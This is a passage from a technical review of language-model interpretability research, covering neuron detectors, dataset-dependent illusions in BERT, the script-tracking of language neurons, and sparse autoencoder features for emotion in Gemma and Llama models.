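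Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector has few misses and few false alarms. In the raw counts, however, paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they had hardly affected the score.

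A neuron with a high rate of false alarms can still be useful to the model. In the anger example, the neuron's activation raises the probability of anger from 1 to 9 per cent, which is too low to conclude that the text is angry, but later layers can combine it with other evidence. If three such neurons were active on the same token and their errors were independent, the probability would be 91 per cent. Real neurons are rarely independent, but the example shows how a group could identify anger reliably even if most of each neuron's activations are false alarms.

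### Patterns that depend on the dataset

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much the result can depend on which texts are used. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from novels. They treated each of the 768 numbers in the model's final state as a neuron and, for each neuron, examined the ten sentences in each collection that produced the highest values.

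On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they were about people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who had seen only one collection would have found its pattern convincing.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in such sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and in 14 per cent of the random sets. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Patterns also appeared in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions through the model's state, about as often as for single neurons.

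"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from the same collection lie close together in the model's state space, and within that region, sentences with similar content form clusters. The most extreme sentences along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model.

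Some directions did keep part of their meaning across collections. The researchers sorted each collection by a neuron's value, split it into fifths, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. It did for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs in a single collection, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four. That 1.9 per cent is still far above chance, though many of the words with the most consistent patterns were very common, such as "can" and "is".

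The neurons in this study were coordinates of BERT's final state, which has no privileged basis, so it is unsurprising that they were no easier to interpret than random directions. Feed-forward neurons may be easier to interpret. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting a particular next token are more likely to behave consistently across datasets. But a neuron that reliably promotes the word "furious" is a reliable indicator only of that word, and a model can express anger without using it.

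The problem may well extend to feed-forward neurons, since few of Maheswaran and Desarkar's emotion neurons were common to all their datasets.

### What a classifier or an explanation shows

Another common way to support a claim about neurons is to train a classifier on the top-ranked ones, for example to recognise anger, and treat its accuracy as evidence that the ranking found the right neurons. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this accuracy also depends on the quality of the classifier, which can hide how good the ranking is. They tested two kinds of classifier with several rankings, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

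In almost half of the combinations, top-ranked neurons gave better accuracy than random ones, and random ones did better than bottom-ranked ones, as expected. In most of the others, the better classifier was more accurate with neurons in a random or reversed order than the other classifier was with the neurons it ranked highest. One classifier also tended to memorize the words' labels, so its accuracy partly reflected vocabulary.

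Even a good classifier and a good neuron ranking show only that the neurons encode the attribute. The model may rely on other neurons, as Antverg and Belinkov showed through interventions. Also, even if an anger classifier built on 50 neurons is accurate, 50 others might have worked equally well.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested short descriptions of what individual neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to, which GPT-4 had written in an earlier project. They took each description to imply two claims, either of which could be wrong. The first is that the neuron is active on every text that refers to the concept described and on no others. The second is causal, that the model's use of the concept depends on the neuron.

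To run the activation test on a supposed anger neuron, researchers would count the angry texts on which it is inactive and the calm texts on which it is active. The base-rate example concerns the second count. Looking through the texts that activate the neuron most strongly can miss both kinds of error. For the causal test, researchers would change the neuron's activation and check whether the model's treatment of anger changes accordingly.

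Even the explanations that GPT-4's scoring method rated most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The explanations may be partly at fault, since a neuron could have a single function that a short description fails to capture. Huang and colleagues question whether natural language is the right format for explanations and whether the neuron is the right level of analysis. The grammar neurons that Niu and colleagues studied had the same problem, because they affected word associations that only partly matched the grammatical rule.

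### What language neurons turned out to track

The entropy method for selecting emotion neurons comes from research on languages, where later studies examined more closely what the selected neurons respond to. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They then converted texts in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into the Latin alphabet and selected language neurons again.

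In Llama 3.2 1B, the two versions of the Hindi text typically shared fewer than 30 per cent of the neurons in either set. The overlap should have been larger if the neurons tracked Hindi as a language. The set for romanized Hindi also shared almost no neurons with the set for English, although English uses the same alphabet. Even removing accent marks from the romanized Hindi produced a largely different set. The larger models showed the same separation, including where they handled the romanized text better.

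The researchers then shuffled the words in each sentence, which destroys the grammar but leaves the spelling intact. This changed the set of selected neurons much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the sets selected before and after shuffling often overlapped by more than 70 per cent. This result also serves as a control, because it shows that altering the text doesn't always change the selection drastically. Verma and colleagues conclude that these neurons track written form more than linguistic structure.

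The neurons on which the models depended most when generating text were those that stayed the same despite changes to the surface form.

Emotion neurons may similarly track the surface form of emotional text. To test this, one could rewrite angry dialogues without emotion words and, separately, shuffle the words of the original dialogues. If the anger neurons' activations changed after the rewriting but not after the shuffling, the neurons would probably be responding to vocabulary. Keeman's vignettes avoid emotion words, but he did not use them to test individual neurons.

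Research on transfer between languages raises a further doubt. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), Mondal and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to use language neurons to improve performance on tasks in particular languages. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues extended this work in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) by raising the neurons' activations in six models, using 18 languages.

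Setting the neurons to high values taken from text in the target language was very effective at changing the output language. With Indonesian prompts, it moved the models' preference towards the answer in the target language in about 90 per cent of cases. But amplifying one language's neurons during a commonsense test in another language lowered accuracy by an average of 3 to 7 points. Amplifying the test language's own neurons changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points on average, though some languages gained more.

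Neurons can thus strongly influence the language of an answer without improving the reasoning behind it. Similarly, amplifying anger neurons might make a reply sound angry without helping the model understand why someone is angry.

Different selection criteria may find more useful neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) looked for neurons that move the model's internal state between the region for one language and a region that several languages share. The paper reports that these transfer neurons are essential for reasoning, but a search for language-selective neurons would have missed some of them because they were not specific to any language.

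### Sparse autoencoder features for emotion

If neurons mix several features, another approach is to learn the feature directions from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $h$ from the model, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and tries to reconstruct the original from that list:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

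In its basic form, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_j |z_j|.$$

The penalty keeps most feature activations at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and researchers hope that each feature will represent one recognisable thing.

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, used existing autoencoders to study emotion in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama autoencoders have about 32,000 features for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The researchers used 9,870 texts whose writers had labelled their own emotions, and ended each prompt by asking for the emotion it implied. They recorded the features at the last token and kept the most active ones for each of six emotions.

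They then grouped the features using machine-written descriptions that came with the autoencoders. An automatic clustering method sorted the descriptions into 82 topics, and GPT-4o mini classified each topic mainly as syntax, concept or emotion. In all three models, syntax features appeared first, then concepts such as events and social roles, and finally emotions.

In one example, an aeroplane hit turbulence and suddenly dropped. Gemma 2 2B's path to the answer "fear" included a feature for stunts and action scenes in layer 16, one for evacuations in layer 17 and one for fear in layer 18. This shows how a model might infer an emotion from a description that doesn't name it.

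Shu and colleagues suggest that linear classifiers can distinguish emotions in the middle layers because those layers represent related concepts, while explicit emotion features appear later. This would reconcile their result with Tak and colleagues' finding that emotion is represented in the intermediate layers. But Shu and colleagues studied the token where the model is prompted to give an emotion word, so some late features may only help the model choose that word. Maheswaran and Desarkar found that instructing a model to name the emotion can keep emotion readable much later in the network.

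The phases also depend on the machine-written descriptions, which can be wrong. Shu and colleagues describe one Gemma feature as related to disgust, but its description refers to identity crises and emotional turmoil. Elsewhere they say they found no disgust-specific features. Either the description or their interpretation of it must be unreliable.

### Causal tests of emotion features

Shu and colleagues set each late emotion feature to zero and measured how far the score for the corresponding emotion label changed. They then traced the features with the largest effects back to features in earlier layers. The resulting sets contain 105 features in Gemma 2 2B, 256 in Gemma 2 9B and 92 in Llama 3.1 8B.

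In Gemma 2 2B, 28 of the 105 features come from the two earlier phases. Most of these concern syntax, and 22 affect more than four emotions. The later features are more specialized, but many still contribute to several emotions. The counts of late features for the six emotions add up to 161, but there are only 77 such features, so each belongs to an average of 2.1 emotions. The average is 2.1 in Gemma 2 9B and 2.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. These averages are close to the 2.0 for Lee and colleagues' selected neurons, but the selection methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

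In every model, disgust and surprise have the fewest late features. But the paper's procedure, as described, should select the same proportion of an equally large pool for each emotion, so it isn't clear why the counts differ. The features' weak effects are better evidence about disgust, since only two disgust-specific features in Gemma 2 2B changed any label's score by more than 0.4. Shu and colleagues conclude that the model recognises disgust by combining related concepts, such as negative sentiment.

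They also learned a multiplier for each causal feature to improve emotion recognition. The table gives the average F1 score over the six emotions:

| Model | Unaltered | Six examples in the prompt | Most active features scaled | Causal features scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

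Scaling random features had no effect. Five training examples per emotion were enough for most of the gain in Gemma 2 2B. Scaling the causal features also improved results on three other datasets, but in the two larger models it worsened predictions of ordinary text, raising perplexity by 8 to 10 per cent.

The largest improvement was for disgust in Gemma 2 2B, where the F1 score rose from 0.28 to 0.68. The learned multipliers increased a feature related to surprise and reduced one related to expressions of anger. Part of the gain may therefore come from a change in the model's bias toward certain labels. Adding a separate learned constant to each label's score might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the comparisons don't test this.

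These tests are good evidence that the selected features influence the answer. Shu and colleagues didn't apply the same procedure to neurons, so the tests don't show whether features work better than neurons.

### Features compared with neurons

Andrylie and colleagues compared language-specific neurons with language-specific sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.2 1B. They selected both with the entropy method, then suppressed each kind. Suppressing a language's features worsened predictions mainly in that language, while the effects of suppressing its neurons were less confined to that language. Amplifying the features, however, often disrupted other languages more than the target language.

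The researchers also identified the language of new texts by counting which language's features were active. This method was slightly less accurate than fastText, a standard tool for the task. Counting neurons worked poorly. In Gemma 2, neither features nor neurons had a clear overall advantage. Features had to meet stricter conditions than neurons to be selected, which may explain some of their advantage in Llama.

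Andrylie and colleagues' results also show weaknesses in features. A feature they classified as specific to Japanese was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. When a language model used the features' descriptions to predict where the features would be active, the average recall was 0.64, so the descriptions missed about a third of the active cases. Like many neuron explanations, the descriptions were based on the examples with the strongest activation and didn't cover the weaker ones.

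The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how the researchers trained it. Shu and colleagues note that wider autoencoders than theirs might separate concepts more finely. An "anger" feature in a small autoencoder could then split into features for different kinds of anger, so the number of anger features would depend as much on the autoencoder as on the model. An autoencoder also reconstructs the model's activations only approximately, so it may lose information about emotion.

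Neurons are part of the model itself, so analyzing them doesn't require a second network. In a study of grammar, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, which is a reason not to dismiss neurons. A group of neurons can be a useful unit of analysis even if each neuron in it is polysemantic.

Features are not necessarily more abstract than neurons, either. When Verma and colleagues compared native and romanized text in Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the two scripts' language neurons rose to about 30 per cent in the middle layers, but the overlap between their features stayed low in every layer. In several languages that use the Latin alphabet, shuffling the words also changed the features more than the neurons. If emotion features behave the same way, an autoencoder might learn one feature for anger in tweets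 and another for anger in novels.
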